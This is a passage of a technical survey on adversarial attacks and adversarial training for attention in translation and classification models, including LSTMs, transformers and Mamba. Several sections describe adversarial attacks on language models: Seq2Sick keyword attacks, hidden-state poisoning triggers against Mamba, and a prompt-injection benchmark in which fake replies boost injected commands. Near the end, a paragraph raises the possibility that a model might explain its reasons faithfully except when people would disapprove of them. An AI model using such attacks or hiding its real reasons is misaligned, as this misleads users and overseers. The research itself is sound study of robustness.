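Forcing a translation model to write a particular sentence is far harder than flipping a yes-or-no classifier's answer, because the model can produce an almost unlimited number of sentences. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) chose two goals of intermediate difficulty. The non-overlapping attack tries to change the output word at every position, and the keyword attack tries to make one or more chosen words appear anywhere in the output.

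For the keyword attack with a single keyword $k$, where $z_t^{(y)}$ is the model's logit for word $y$ at step $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\min_t \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

The inner difference is negative when $k$ is the model's top choice at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ sets how large a lead is enough. The outer minimum lets the attack use whichever position is easiest. With several keywords, the attack also has to stop them from competing for the same position.

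Text is also difficult to attack because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small amount. When Cheng and colleagues optimised the word vectors freely and then rounded each to the nearest real word, all 100 keyword attacks failed. They therefore mapped the vectors back to real words at every step and added a penalty that leaves most words unchanged.

They tested word-based LSTM models with attention on summarisation and on English-to-German translation. The summarisation figures are ranges over three datasets.

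| Goal | Summarisation, success | Words changed | Translation, success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 84–86% | 2.2–2.9 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5.0–5.6 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37–43% | 8.9–9.4 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The translation inputs averaged 11.5 words, so the three-keyword attack rewrote nearly half of each sentence. Some successful attacks also look like correct model behaviour. To get "police arrest" into a summary, the attack inserted "detectives" and "apprehended" into the article, and the model summarised the altered text. The non-overlapping goal is easier than its name suggests because a word may reappear at a different position. In one example, "Wasser" appears in both translations.

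Cheng and colleagues report that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate on a transformer than on their LSTM. But the transformer took subwords (pieces of words) as input, while the LSTM took whole words, so the difference may not come from self-attention.

In Hsieh and colleagues' translation test, the greedy attack was probably too weak to measure how vulnerable either model was. It succeeded only 27.5% of the time with up to three word changes, while *Seq2Sick* placed one keyword in an LSTM translator's output every time by changing 1.8 words on average, although on a different dataset.

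### What else differed between the models

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) reports a fairer translation test, with mixed results. It compares an LSTM and a transformer trained on the same data, each in a whole-word and a subword version. The attack changed three words per sentence, either by replacing them with words that have similar vectors or by swapping their letters. The table shows the percentage drop in chrF, averaged over three source languages. chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

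| Attack | Input units | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar words | Whole words | 15.3 | 19.8 |
| Similar words | Subwords | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| Swapped letters | Whole words | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| Swapped letters | Subwords | 19.2 | 17.7 |

Replacing words with similar ones harmed the transformer more than the recurrent model, while swapping letters harmed it slightly less. Switching from whole words to subwords helped both models against swapped letters more than changing the architecture did. Tokenisation also matters when both models are transformers. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), writing the prompt in capitals reduced the accuracy of a standard subword model three times as much as that of a model that builds words from bytes.

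The effects of size and pre-training are harder to separate from those of architecture. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) gives a BiLSTM with 1 million parameters the same tokeniser as BERT and compares both with Google's 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models. The BiLSTM was clearly the easiest to attack. But BERT was harder to attack than either Gemma model on three of four tasks, so greater size did not make the transformers more robust.

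Models of similar size without pre-training provide some evidence for the 2019 ranking. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers learn functions with lower sensitivity than LSTMs do, meaning that changing one input is less likely to change the answer. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses this bias toward simple functions to explain why transformers performed better than LSTMs with random noise on some simple logical functions. The same bias could explain Hsieh and colleagues' classification results without their theorem, though random noise is much milder than an attack.

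Stronger attacks have since closed most of the gap. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, attacked a BiLSTM and BERT on five tasks. An older attack, BERT-ATTACK, succeeded on average on 85% of texts with the BiLSTM and 72% with BERT. Their own attack, which explores several sequences of edits at once, raised these averages to 99% and 95%. On rumour detection, however, it still failed on a fifth of the texts with BERT. These rates overstate the danger, because human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the altered texts, most of them made to attack a third model, kept their meaning.

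Training can matter far more than architecture. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) penalised models during training for reacting strongly to small input changes. On IMDb reviews, a BiLSTM's accuracy under three attacks rose from below 2% to between 77% and 84%. BERT's accuracy under a different attack rose from 10.3% to 90.6%.

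### Newer recurrent designs

State-space models revive recurrence for long texts. Mamba, the best-known one, updates a hidden state as follows:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current token, so the text influences how much of its earlier state the recurrent model keeps. If each of six tokens halves what the state already held, less than 2% remains. After the same six tokens, a transformer can still attend to the earlier ones.

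Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, turned this into an attack. They placed a short trigger text after a scientific abstract, added six more abstracts, and asked true-or-false questions about the first one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seven triggers lowered Mamba-2.8b's score from 0.24 to an average of 0.09. The score of Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, rose from 0.03 to 0.05.

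Pythia scored so low without a trigger that its score had little room to fall, so the matched comparison is weak evidence about its robustness. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that scored 1.00 without a trigger and never fell below 0.98 with one. But SmolLM3 had been trained to follow instructions, and they knew of no Mamba model of similar size with such training, so differences in ability could still explain part of the gap.

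Adding attention may help. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven eighths of the blocks are Mamba, kept a score of at least 0.99 under the same triggers. It did worse on a prompt-injection benchmark, where a fake reply placed before the injected command made attacks 1.46 times as successful. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute Jamba's weakness there to its recurrent state, but the same fake reply also made attacks 1.46 times as successful on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a pure transformer.

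An attack designed for recurrent models will make them look weak. Attention-Fool is likewise tailored to dot-product attention, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) uses a language model's attention weights to build stronger prompt injections. A fair ranking would need the best available attack on each architecture and models of equal size and ability.

Results outside language are mixed. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that VMamba, an image model, resisted attacks better than transformers, but this advantage did not scale well to larger versions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), an attack that follows the sign of the gradient multiplied Mamba's forecasting error by 17 and a transformer's by less than 2. The paper does not present this as a ranking of the two models, because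 neither could forecast returns with any real skill.

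## How does adversarial training of attention work in recurrent models?

Adversarial training makes a harmful change to a model's input or internal computation at each training step, and trains the model to perform well despite it. Around 2020, two groups applied it to attention in recurrent models, with aims that look contradictory. Kitada and Iyatomi trained classifiers to keep their answers when the attention scores change slightly, while Moradi and colleagues trained translation models to change their output when the attention weights change a lot.

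### Attention AT

Kitada and Iyatomi started from Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM classifier. Their method, Attention AT, looks for the perturbation $r$ of length at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most when added to the attention scores $e$. An exact search would be slow, so they approximate the loss by a straight line:

$$\mathcal{L}(e + r) \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + g^\top r, \qquad g = \nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e)$$

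For a fixed length, $g^\top r$ is largest when $r$ points in the same direction as $g$. The method therefore scales the gradient to length $\epsilon$:

$$r_{\text{AT}} = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The model then makes its prediction again with the perturbed scores, and training minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L}(e) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(e + r_{\text{AT}})$$

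Kitada and Iyatomi set $\lambda$ to 1. The method computes a new perturbation at every training step, because the direction that most increases the loss changes as the model learns.

In a yes-or-no classifier, let $b_i$ be word $i$'s contribution per unit of attention, $z$ the weighted average of these contributions, $p$ the predicted probability of "yes", and $y$ the correct answer (1 or 0). The gradient is then

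$$g_i = (p - y)\, \alpha_i\, (b_i - z)$$

A model can shrink this gradient in several ways. It can become more confident, so that $p - y$ is close to zero, or put nearly all its attention on one word, so that $\alpha_i(b_i - z)$ is close to zero for every word. The encoder can also copy the evidence into all the hidden states until their contributions are about equal. The answer then hardly depends on where the model attends, which is the weakness that Jain and Wallace found. The training loss rewards this solution as well as the others.

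### One update with numbers

In the earlier three-word film review, the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the contributions are 1, 1 and −9. If the correct answer is "positive", the gradient of the loss is (−0.28, −0.10, 0.39), so the loss increases fastest when the first two scores fall and the third rises. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the perturbation is (−0.29, −0.11, 0.39).

For simplicity, the table applies the training update directly to the scores, with a step size of 0.1. In a real model, the update changes the parameters that produce the scores.

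| | Scores | Attention weights | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| With the perturbation | 1.71, 0.89, 0.39 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| After an ordinary update | 2.03, 1.01, −0.04 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| After an adversarial update | 2.09, 1.04, −0.12 | 0.69, 0.24, 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

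The adversarial update moves the scores about three times as far as the ordinary update, in nearly the same direction. Counting the ordinary loss twice would by itself double the step. The rest of the increase comes from the steeper gradient at the perturbed scores, where the model's prediction is wrong.

### The version built on score differences

Attention iAT (the "i" stands for "interpretable") adapts a 2018 method by Sato and colleagues, which perturbs word embeddings in the direction of other words in the vocabulary. For each word $t$, Attention iAT takes the differences between its score and the scores of all the words in the sentence, and scales this list of differences to length 1. It then multiplies them by adjustable coefficients $\beta_{tk}$ and adds them up:

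$$\tilde d_{tk} = \frac{e_t - e_k}{\sqrt{\sum_l (e_t - e_l)^2}}, \qquad r_t = \sum_k \beta_{tk}\, \tilde d_{tk}$$

The adversary looks for the coefficients that raise the loss most while keeping their total length to at most $\epsilon$. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that the scaling amplifies small differences between words, so the model learns to separate important words from unimportant ones more clearly.

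The equations don't support this explanation. An embedding is a vector that can move in many directions, but a score is a single number that can only go up or down. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\beta_{tk}$ is $g_t \tilde d_{tk}$. All these gradients together have the same length as $g$, because each word's scaled differences have length 1. Scaling them to length $\epsilon$ and substituting them into the formula for $r_t$ gives

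$$r_t = \epsilon\, \frac{g_t}{\lVert g \rVert_2} \sum_k \tilde d_{tk}^{\,2} = \epsilon\, \frac{g_t}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

This is exactly the perturbation in Attention AT, unless all the scores are equal, in which case the differences can't be scaled. If Attention iAT really performs better, the reason must be a detail such as how the code scales the coefficients or whether training also sends gradients through the score differences. Variation between training runs could also explain some of the gap.

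### Training without labels

Attention AT needs the correct answer to compute its loss. Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement. Their new method, Attention VAT, looks for the perturbation that changes the model's own prediction most, whether or not that prediction is correct:

$$r_{\text{VAT}} = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid e) \parallel p(\cdot \mid e + r)\big)$$

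The training loss is the ordinary loss on the labelled texts plus this divergence averaged over labelled and unlabelled texts. The divergence and its gradient are zero at $r = 0$, so the search has to start from a small nonzero perturbation.

For a yes-or-no classifier and a small $r$, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,(u^\top r)^2, \qquad u_i = \alpha_i (b_i - z)$$

It is largest when $r$ points along $u$ or directly against it. Attention AT's perturbation lies on the same line, and the label only determines its direction. This helps explain why the method can work without labels. Attention iVAT applies the score differences from Attention iAT to the new objective.

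On SST, Attention VAT reached an F1 of 83.18 using 50,000 unlabelled sentences, about seven times the number of labelled ones. Attention AT scored 81.72 without them. But an older method that perturbs word embeddings scored 83.04 with the same kind of unlabelled data, so most of the improvement over Attention AT probably comes from the extra text. Attention VAT's advantage over the older method was larger on questions about CNN news stories, where its accuracy was 64.93% against 63.74%.

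Kitada and Iyatomi also compared the attention weights with passages that people had marked as evidence in film reviews. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary model's attention scored 0.563 at identifying the marked words, and Attention iVAT's scored 0.651. This makes the heatmaps more plausible to people, but the evidence people mark may differ from what the model relies on.

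### How much of the gain needs an adversary?

In the first paper, Kitada and Iyatomi included a control that added random noise to the attention scores during training. The table gives F1 for SST, IMDb and AG News and accuracy for the other tasks, all in percent. (The paper labels MultiNLI accuracy as micro-F1.) Brackets show the correlation between attention and gradient-based word importance.

| Task | Ordinary training | Random noise | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
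|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentences | 79.27 (0.652) | 81.90 (0.531) | 81.72 (0.852) | 82.20 (0.876) |
| IMDb reviews | 88.77 (0.788) | 89.79 (0.628) | 90.00 (0.819) | 90.21 (0.861) |
| AG News | 95.27 (0.822) | 96.08 (0.792) | 96.12 (0.835) | 96.19 (0.891) |
| CNN questions | 64.95 (0.765) | 65.78 (0.614) | 65.93 (0.771) | 66.17 (0.784) |
| bAbI questions, two facts | 45.10 (0.459) | 80.60 (0.584) | 82.30 (0.632) | 85.40 (0.710) |
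| MultiNLI entailment | 60.26 (0.541) | 60.97 (0.547) | 61.17 (0.626) | 61.34 (0.668) |

Random noise produces most of the accuracy gain that adversarial perturbations do. On SST, it achieved 90% of Attention iAT's gain over ordinary training and did slightly better than Attention AT. The remaining 0.3-point gap between noise and Attention iAT is about five of the 1,821 test sentences. Across the paper's ten tasks, noise achieved about two thirds or more of Attention iAT's gain.

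The ordinary SST model may also have been a weak baseline. Wiegreffe and Pinter's model of the same type scored 83.1 on this dataset, and 82.2 with its attention weights all frozen at the same value. The two papers may have prepared the data differently, but it is hard to attribute a score of 82.20 to better attention when a model with uniform attention did equally well.

Random noise should have a much weaker effect than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In an 18-word sentence, the average length in SST, the part of a random perturbation that lies along the gradient is typically only $1/\sqrt{18}$, or 24%, of the perturbation's size. Noise still helped a lot, which suggests that the models benefited mainly from regularisation, meaning any disturbance that makes them less likely to fit the training data too closely.

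Noise lowered the correlations on eight of the ten tasks, while Attention iAT raised them on all ten. Adversarial perturbations evidently affect the correlations in a way that noise doesn't, but it is less clear that higher correlations make attention a better explanation.

One problem is that the gradient that reaches a word through its own hidden state contains that word's attention weight as a factor, so some agreement between the two is built in. Another problem is the choice of correlation measure. Jain and Wallace compared rankings with Kendall's τ, but Kitada and Iyatomi used Pearson's correlation because the order of very small weights is mostly noise. This is a reasonable concern, but a single large value can dominate Pearson's correlation. For example, if the attention weights are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and the gradients are 0.90, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, Pearson's correlation is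 0.998 and Kendall's τ is 0. Kitada and Iyatomi observed that Attention AT tended to focus strongly on a few words, which could raise Pearson's correlation even if the weights and gradients of the other words agreed no better.

The two papers also give different correlations for the ordinary SST model, 0.652 in the first and 0.852 in the second. The second figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the one for Attention AT, and the ordinary models' figures for IMDb and AG News are the same in both papers. If 0.852 were correct, Attention AT would not have raised the correlation on SST.

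### Robustness that nobody attacked

Both papers cite Jain and Wallace's work as their motivation, but neither repeats its search for adversarial attention distributions on the trained models. The result of such a search is hard to predict. However the model was trained, a yes-or-no classifier reading an 18-word sentence has 16 directions in which the attention weights can change without changing the output. Sharper attention could limit how far the weights can move in those directions, but an encoder that spreads the evidence over all its states would let them move further.

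The papers don't attack the models' inputs either. The second one treats better prediction on ordinary test data as evidence of robustness, but a model can predict well and still be easy to attack. In the first paper, Kitada and Iyatomi varied $\epsilon$ from 0 to 30 during training and found that performance on validation data hardly changed. This shows that the method needs little tuning, but not how much tampering the finished model can withstand.

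*SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Attention AT failed. The model classified "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% probability. When Hu and colleagues replaced "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible", the model classified the sentence as positive with 56.8% probability. The prediction did not change for a model trained with perturbed word embeddings or for one trained with Hu and colleagues' own method. This is weak evidence, because it is a single sentence chosen by the developers of a competing method. Still, synonyms change the hidden states as well as the attention scores, and Attention AT trains only against changes to the scores.

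Hu and colleagues also object that Attention AT doesn't keep the new attention weights close to the old ones. They instead propose weights $\tilde\alpha$ that meet three conditions: the prediction must stay close to the original, the highest-weighted words must mostly stay the same, and small changes to $\tilde\alpha$ must have little effect on the output. The second condition assumes that the original attention weights were worth preserving.

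The last condition has a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as an output that doesn't change, however much the attention weights change. A model that ignored those weights completely would meet this ideal, but its heatmap would be worthless as an explanation.

Kitada and Iyatomi tested only recurrent models and left self-attention and translation for future work. The methods in Kitada's dissertation summary, *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (Kitada, 2023), are still based mainly on recurrent models, though Kitada expects them to work with any kind of attention.

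### Training a translation model to react

Moradi and colleagues' 2021 paper starts from the opposite concern. In their earlier work, a recurrent translation model often produced the same word when they moved its attention elsewhere, and they wanted to train a model that would not. They used the same three stress tests as in 2019: removing the largest attention weight, making all the weights equal, and shuffling them so that the largest one moves.

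They define a model's faithfulness as the share of output tokens that change under the stress tests:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of tokens that pass the stress tests}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

To raise this share, they added a term to the ordinary translation loss. If $\hat y$ is the word that the model produces with its own attention weights and $c'$ is the context vector under altered weights, the new term is

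$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{faith}} = \ln p(\hat y \mid x, c')$$

Minimising the adversarial loss lowers the probability of the original word when the attention weights are wrong. The combined version uses all three tests, weighted 0.5 for removing the top attention weight, 0.375 for making the attention weights equal and 0.125 for shuffling them.

Training with this objective from the start worked poorly. Moradi and colleagues found that a model must first assign reasonable probabilities to correct translations before it can learn to lower those probabilities when its attention is altered. They therefore trained an ordinary model first and then fine-tuned it with the new term.

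They also clipped the term at 2.5 for each token, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Clipping removes any reward for pushing a probability below $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%.

Clipping matters so much because the slope of $\ln p$ with respect to the original word's logit is $1-p$. If the word keeps a probability of 0.99 under altered attention, the slope is only 0.01, although this is where the model most needs to change. Once the probability has fallen to 0.1, the slope is 0.9, and training without clipping would keep lowering the probability. A penalty of $-\ln(1-p)$ would have a slope of $p$, which is largest in the worst cases and shrinks as the probability falls, even without clipping.

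The table shows the percentage of tokens that changed under each test in Czech-to-English translation.

| Stress test | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top weight removed | 83% | 91% | 46% | 83% |
| Equal weights | 90% | 99% | 48% | 98% |
| Shuffled weights | 94% | 98% | 64% | 98% |
| All three | 78% | 89% | 33% | 82% |

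In German-to-English translation, 89% of content words passed all three tests after fine-tuning, up from 76%. Function words, which depend less on the source sentence, improved much more, from 32% to 86%.

Translation quality, measured by BLEU and averaged over three training runs, rose from 19.68 to 20.40 for Czech and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German. The ordinary models had received extra training to make the comparison fair. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the new term stops the decoder from relying too much on the preceding words. In one example, the German sentence means that everything is here and everything is online. The ordinary model translated it as "it's all right it's all online", while the fine-tuned model correctly used "here" instead of "right".

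The fine-tuned models became more faithful without concentrating their attention. In the Czech model, the spread of attention rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 means all the weight is on one word and 1 means the weights are equal. When Moradi and colleagues trained a separate model to concentrate its attention, the spread fell to 0.11, but the share of content words that passed all three tests also fell, from 78% to 73%. This is a reason to be careful with Kitada and Iyatomi's claim that "cleaner" heatmaps make a model more interpretable.

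### Can one model do both?

Attention AT requires a model's answer to stay the same under every small change to the attention scores, while the stress tests require it to change when the attention weights change a lot. These goals are compatible as long as no change counts as both small and large.

Suppose the scores are again 2, 1 and 0, but the contributions are now 3, −3 and −3, so only the first word is evidence for "positive".

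| Change to the attention | Attention weights | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Worst perturbation of length 0.5 | 0.51, 0.37, 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Top weight removed | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.27 |
| First two weights swapped | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.18 |

A model can be both robust and responsive, since this classifier keeps its answer under every perturbation of length 0.5 or less and changes it under all three stress tests.

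The goals conflict when $\epsilon$ is too large. A perturbation of (−1, 0, 1), which has length 1.41, makes scores of 2, 1 and 0 equal, so no model with these scores can both resist all perturbations of that length and react to equal weights. For a text of $T$ words whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, making all the weights equal takes a perturbation of length $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. With $\sigma = 1$, that is 4.2 for an 18-word sentence and 13 for an average IMDb review of 171 words.

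Kitada and Iyatomi tried values of $\epsilon$ up to 30. A perturbation of length 30 can change the gap between two scores by as much as 42, which is enough to redirect nearly all the attention in a short sentence unless the original gaps are very large. To withstand this, a model would need either such gaps or hidden states that all lead to the same answer. The steady validation results don't show whether the model had either of these, or whether it failed to resist the largest perturbations and learned from the unperturbed examples.

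Moradi and colleagues state that robustness was not their goal, and neither they nor Kitada and Iyatomi trained a model on both objectives. Training on both would require choosing $\epsilon$ by how far the attention weights can move before the heatmap means something different. Kitada and Iyatomi chose it by validation accuracy, which does not ensure that the heatmap's meaning is preserved.

### Does passing the tests prove faithfulness?

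Moradi and colleagues trained their models to pass the same tests they used to measure faithfulness. A model could pass them by learning to recognise unnatural attention. For example, equal weights always produce the average of the source states, which may differ from any context vector the decoder normally receives. A decoder that detected this could switch to a different word, yet still predict "the" from the preceding English whenever attention looked normal.

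Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a text classifier that cheats in this way. The test they studied removes the words an explanation highlights and measures how far the model's confidence drops. Their classifier first detects whether those words have been removed. If they have, it assigns almost no confidence to the original answer. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction unchanged.

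For attention-based explanations of film reviews, this raised the score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any explanation or prediction on complete texts. It even raised the score for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best genuine method scored without cheating.

Hsia and colleagues designed their program to cheat, but there is no direct evidence that Moradi and colleagues' models learned to do so. The BLEU gains suggest that the fine-tuned decoder made better use of the source sentence. Merely learning to detect altered attention weights would not explain those gains. Training on one test also improved results on others. For example, when the Czech model trained only on shuffled weights, the share of function words that changed under equal weights rose from 48% to 97%.

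But this transfer was uneven. The German model trained only on equal weights improved from 90% to 98% for content words when tested with equal weights, but stayed at 81% when tested with the top weight removed. The model seems to have learned to react to one kind of tampering rather than to rely more on attention in general.

The measure also counts any change of word as a success, even if the new word makes no sense. When the group set all the attention weights to zero in their 2019 experiments, the decoder kept only commas, so by this standard it would have seemed almost perfectly faithful. The shuffling test is also lenient because, as the 2021 paper describes it, the program keeps shuffling until the output changes, so one successful shuffle is enough to pass, whereas Jain and Wallace looked for a single set of weights that preserves the output. Moradi's thesis reports that shuffling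 exposed less unfaithful behaviour than the other tests, and attributes this to the misleading source words that shuffling brings into the context vector. The repeated attempts may also be part of the reason.

A stricter check would use changes that the model never saw in training, including a search for weights that keep the output the same. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that even a good test can lose its value once developers optimise for it, because the new models' scores may no longer reflect the quality it is meant to measure. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) raises the same concern about large language models' explanations of their own answers. If training rewards both faithfulness scores and human approval, a model might learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

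## What changes when adversarial training is applied to self-attention?

Kitada and Iyatomi's recurrent classifiers compute one attention score per word, so Attention AT perturbs a single list of scores. For a 128-token text, BERT-base computes a 128-by-128 matrix of scores in each of its 144 heads, or about 2.4 million scores in total. Perturbing the scores in an early layer also changes the scores in all later layers.

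### Where to perturb, and by how much

Adversarial training requires choosing which layers and heads the adversary may perturb, how to limit the perturbation, and how to divide that limit. If the whole perturbation is limited to length $\epsilon$ and the adversary spreads it evenly over 2.4 million scores, each score moves by only $\epsilon/1{,}536$. If every row of every matrix instead has its own limit of $\epsilon$, the total length can reach $136\epsilon$. The same $\epsilon$ can therefore allow only a negligible attack in one design but a strong one in another.

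Dividing the limit equally may also waste much of it. *May I have your Attention?* measured how much small changes in each head's attention affect the probability of an attacker's target text, and found that most heads had very little effect. The paper used these measurements to plan attacks, but a developer could use them to choose which heads to perturb in training.

Adversarial training is also limited by compute, because an adversary that takes $K$ gradient steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes through the network for each training step. Perturbing attention scores can take a lot of memory too. On a 2,048-token text, Llama-2-7B computes more than two billion attention scores, while the hidden states of one layer have about 8.4 million components. This may be one reason why most work on large models perturbs hidden states or embeddings instead.

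### Adversarial Self-Attention

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, trained a small network to act as the adversary, so they didn't need a new search for every text. In each layer, this network computes its own queries and keys from the hidden states and converts their products into a mask $\mu$, whose entries are 0 or minus infinity. The layer adds the mask to its scores:

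$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \mu\right)V$$

An entry of minus infinity deletes a link between two tokens, as in Geva and colleagues' attention knockout.

Deleting a link is not a small change to a score, so a limit on the perturbation's length would not work here. Wu and colleagues instead charge the adversary for each deletion. If $p$ and $p_\mu$ are the model's predictions without and with the mask, and $N(\mu)$ is the number of deleted links in all layers, the adversary maximises

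$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p_\mu) - \tau N(\mu)$$

(The paper adds the last term instead of subtracting it, which fits its description only if the term counts the remaining links.) The model minimises its ordinary loss plus the same divergence. Reversing the sign of the gradient before it reaches the adversary lets one backward pass train both the model and the adversary.

Using the same penalty for deleting a link in every layer also determines how the attack is divided between layers. The adversary deleted the largest share of links near the bottom of the network, and the share fell at almost every layer toward the top. Wu and colleagues explain that a text's vectors become more alike as they pass through the layers, so attention matters less near the top. The pattern may also arise because each layer depends on the ones below it, so a deletion near the bottom affects more of the network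 for the same penalty.

This training raised the average score on seven language tasks from 76.4 to 77.6 for BERT and from 79.7 to 81.0 for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pre-training. Wu and colleagues also compared the learned mask with simpler ways of deleting links. The table gives BERT's accuracy on two benchmarks with deliberately misleading examples and its F1 on WNUT-17, a test of recognising rare names.

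| Links deleted in training | PAWS-QQP | HellaSWAG | WNUT-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| Random | 86.1 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| Those with the largest weights | 84.6 | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| Chosen by the adversary | 87.7 | 40.8 | 49.8 |

Random deletion achieved almost three quarters of the adversary's gain on PAWS-QQP and HellaSWAG, much like the random noise in Kitada and Iyatomi's experiments, but only a fifth on WNUT-17. Deleting the links with the largest weights worked worst of the three methods on every test, which is more evidence that a link's weight is a poor measure of its influence. DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points on the three benchmarks with misleading examples, which is no larger than the variation between runs.

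These benchmarks consist of examples that people prepared in advance. Wu and colleagues didn't attack the finished models, so they showed better performance on difficult text, not resistance to an attacker who adapts to the model. The method also creates a problem for anyone who reads the heatmaps, because Wu and colleagues, unlike Moradi and colleagues, trained models to keep their output when attention changes a lot. The better this works, the easier it should be to find very different attention weights that give the same output.

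In the paper's own measurements, training on 512-token texts took about twice as long as usual, although its introduction describes the method as having no training overhead.

### Calibrating attention in translation

A learned mask can also help correct attention. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Calibration for Transformer in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a mask network to find the source words that matter most for each output word, then increased the attention on those words. They applied this to all 48 cross-attention heads of a standard transformer and did not change self-attention.

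For source word $j$, the mask network produces a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1. The perturbed weight is a mixture of the original weight $a_j$ and the uniform weight $1/n$:

$$a_j^{p} = m_j a_j + \frac{1-m_j}{n}$$

The mask network tries to make the translation worse while keeping most of the $m_j$ close to 1. A low $m_j$ is supposed to identify an important word, so the correction multiplies that word's weight by up to $e \approx 2.72$:

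$$a_j^{c} = a_j\, e^{1-m_j}$$

This reasoning works for words with above-average attention, since the perturbation lowers their weight. If a word has less than $1/n$ of the attention, the perturbation raises its weight. In a ten-word sentence, setting $m_j$ to 0 raises a weight of 0.01 to 0.1. If the translation then gets worse, the extra attention was harmful, yet the correction still increases the word's weight from 0.01 to 0.027.

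Lu and colleagues tried three ways of combining the corrected weights with the original ones: a fixed mixture, a mixture that shifts toward the corrected weights during training, and a learned gate that sets the proportions for each output word. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Translation | Ordinary | Fixed | Gradual | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 48.24 | 48.44 | 48.74 | 49.00 |
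| English to German | 27.37 | 27.38 | 28.10 | 27.75 |
| English to Latvian | 16.26 | 16.54 | 16.35 | 16.83 |
| Latvian to English | 17.76 | 18.45 | 18.12 | 18.71 |
| English to Finnish | 22.01 | 22.42 | 22.40 | 22.55 |
| Finnish to English | 26.07 | 26.20 | 26.39 | 26.67 |
| English to Romanian | 22.56 | 23.10 | 23.27 | 24.00 |
| Romanian to English | 27.53 | 28.02 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

The gate improved every score, by 0.38 to 1.44 BLEU, and helped most on English to Romanian, which had the least training data. The paper reports no control that uses random masks or puts the mask network's six million parameters to another use, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from identifying important words. The masks agreed with gradient-based importance only slightly better than attention did (Kendall's τ of about 0.22 versus 0.17).

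The correction affected layers differently in the two language pairs that Lu and colleagues analysed. For English to German, it changed the lower layers most, with a JSD of 0.078 in the first layer and 0.043 in the fifth. It made attention more even in the first three layers and more concentrated in the last three. For Chinese to English, the changes were slightly larger in the upper layers, and attention became more even only in the first layer. Lu and colleagues suspect that differences between the languages are responsible, but this is a guess, since they analysed only two pairs. In both pairs, the correction changed attention most where the original weights were spread over many words.

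### Perturbing embeddings and hidden states

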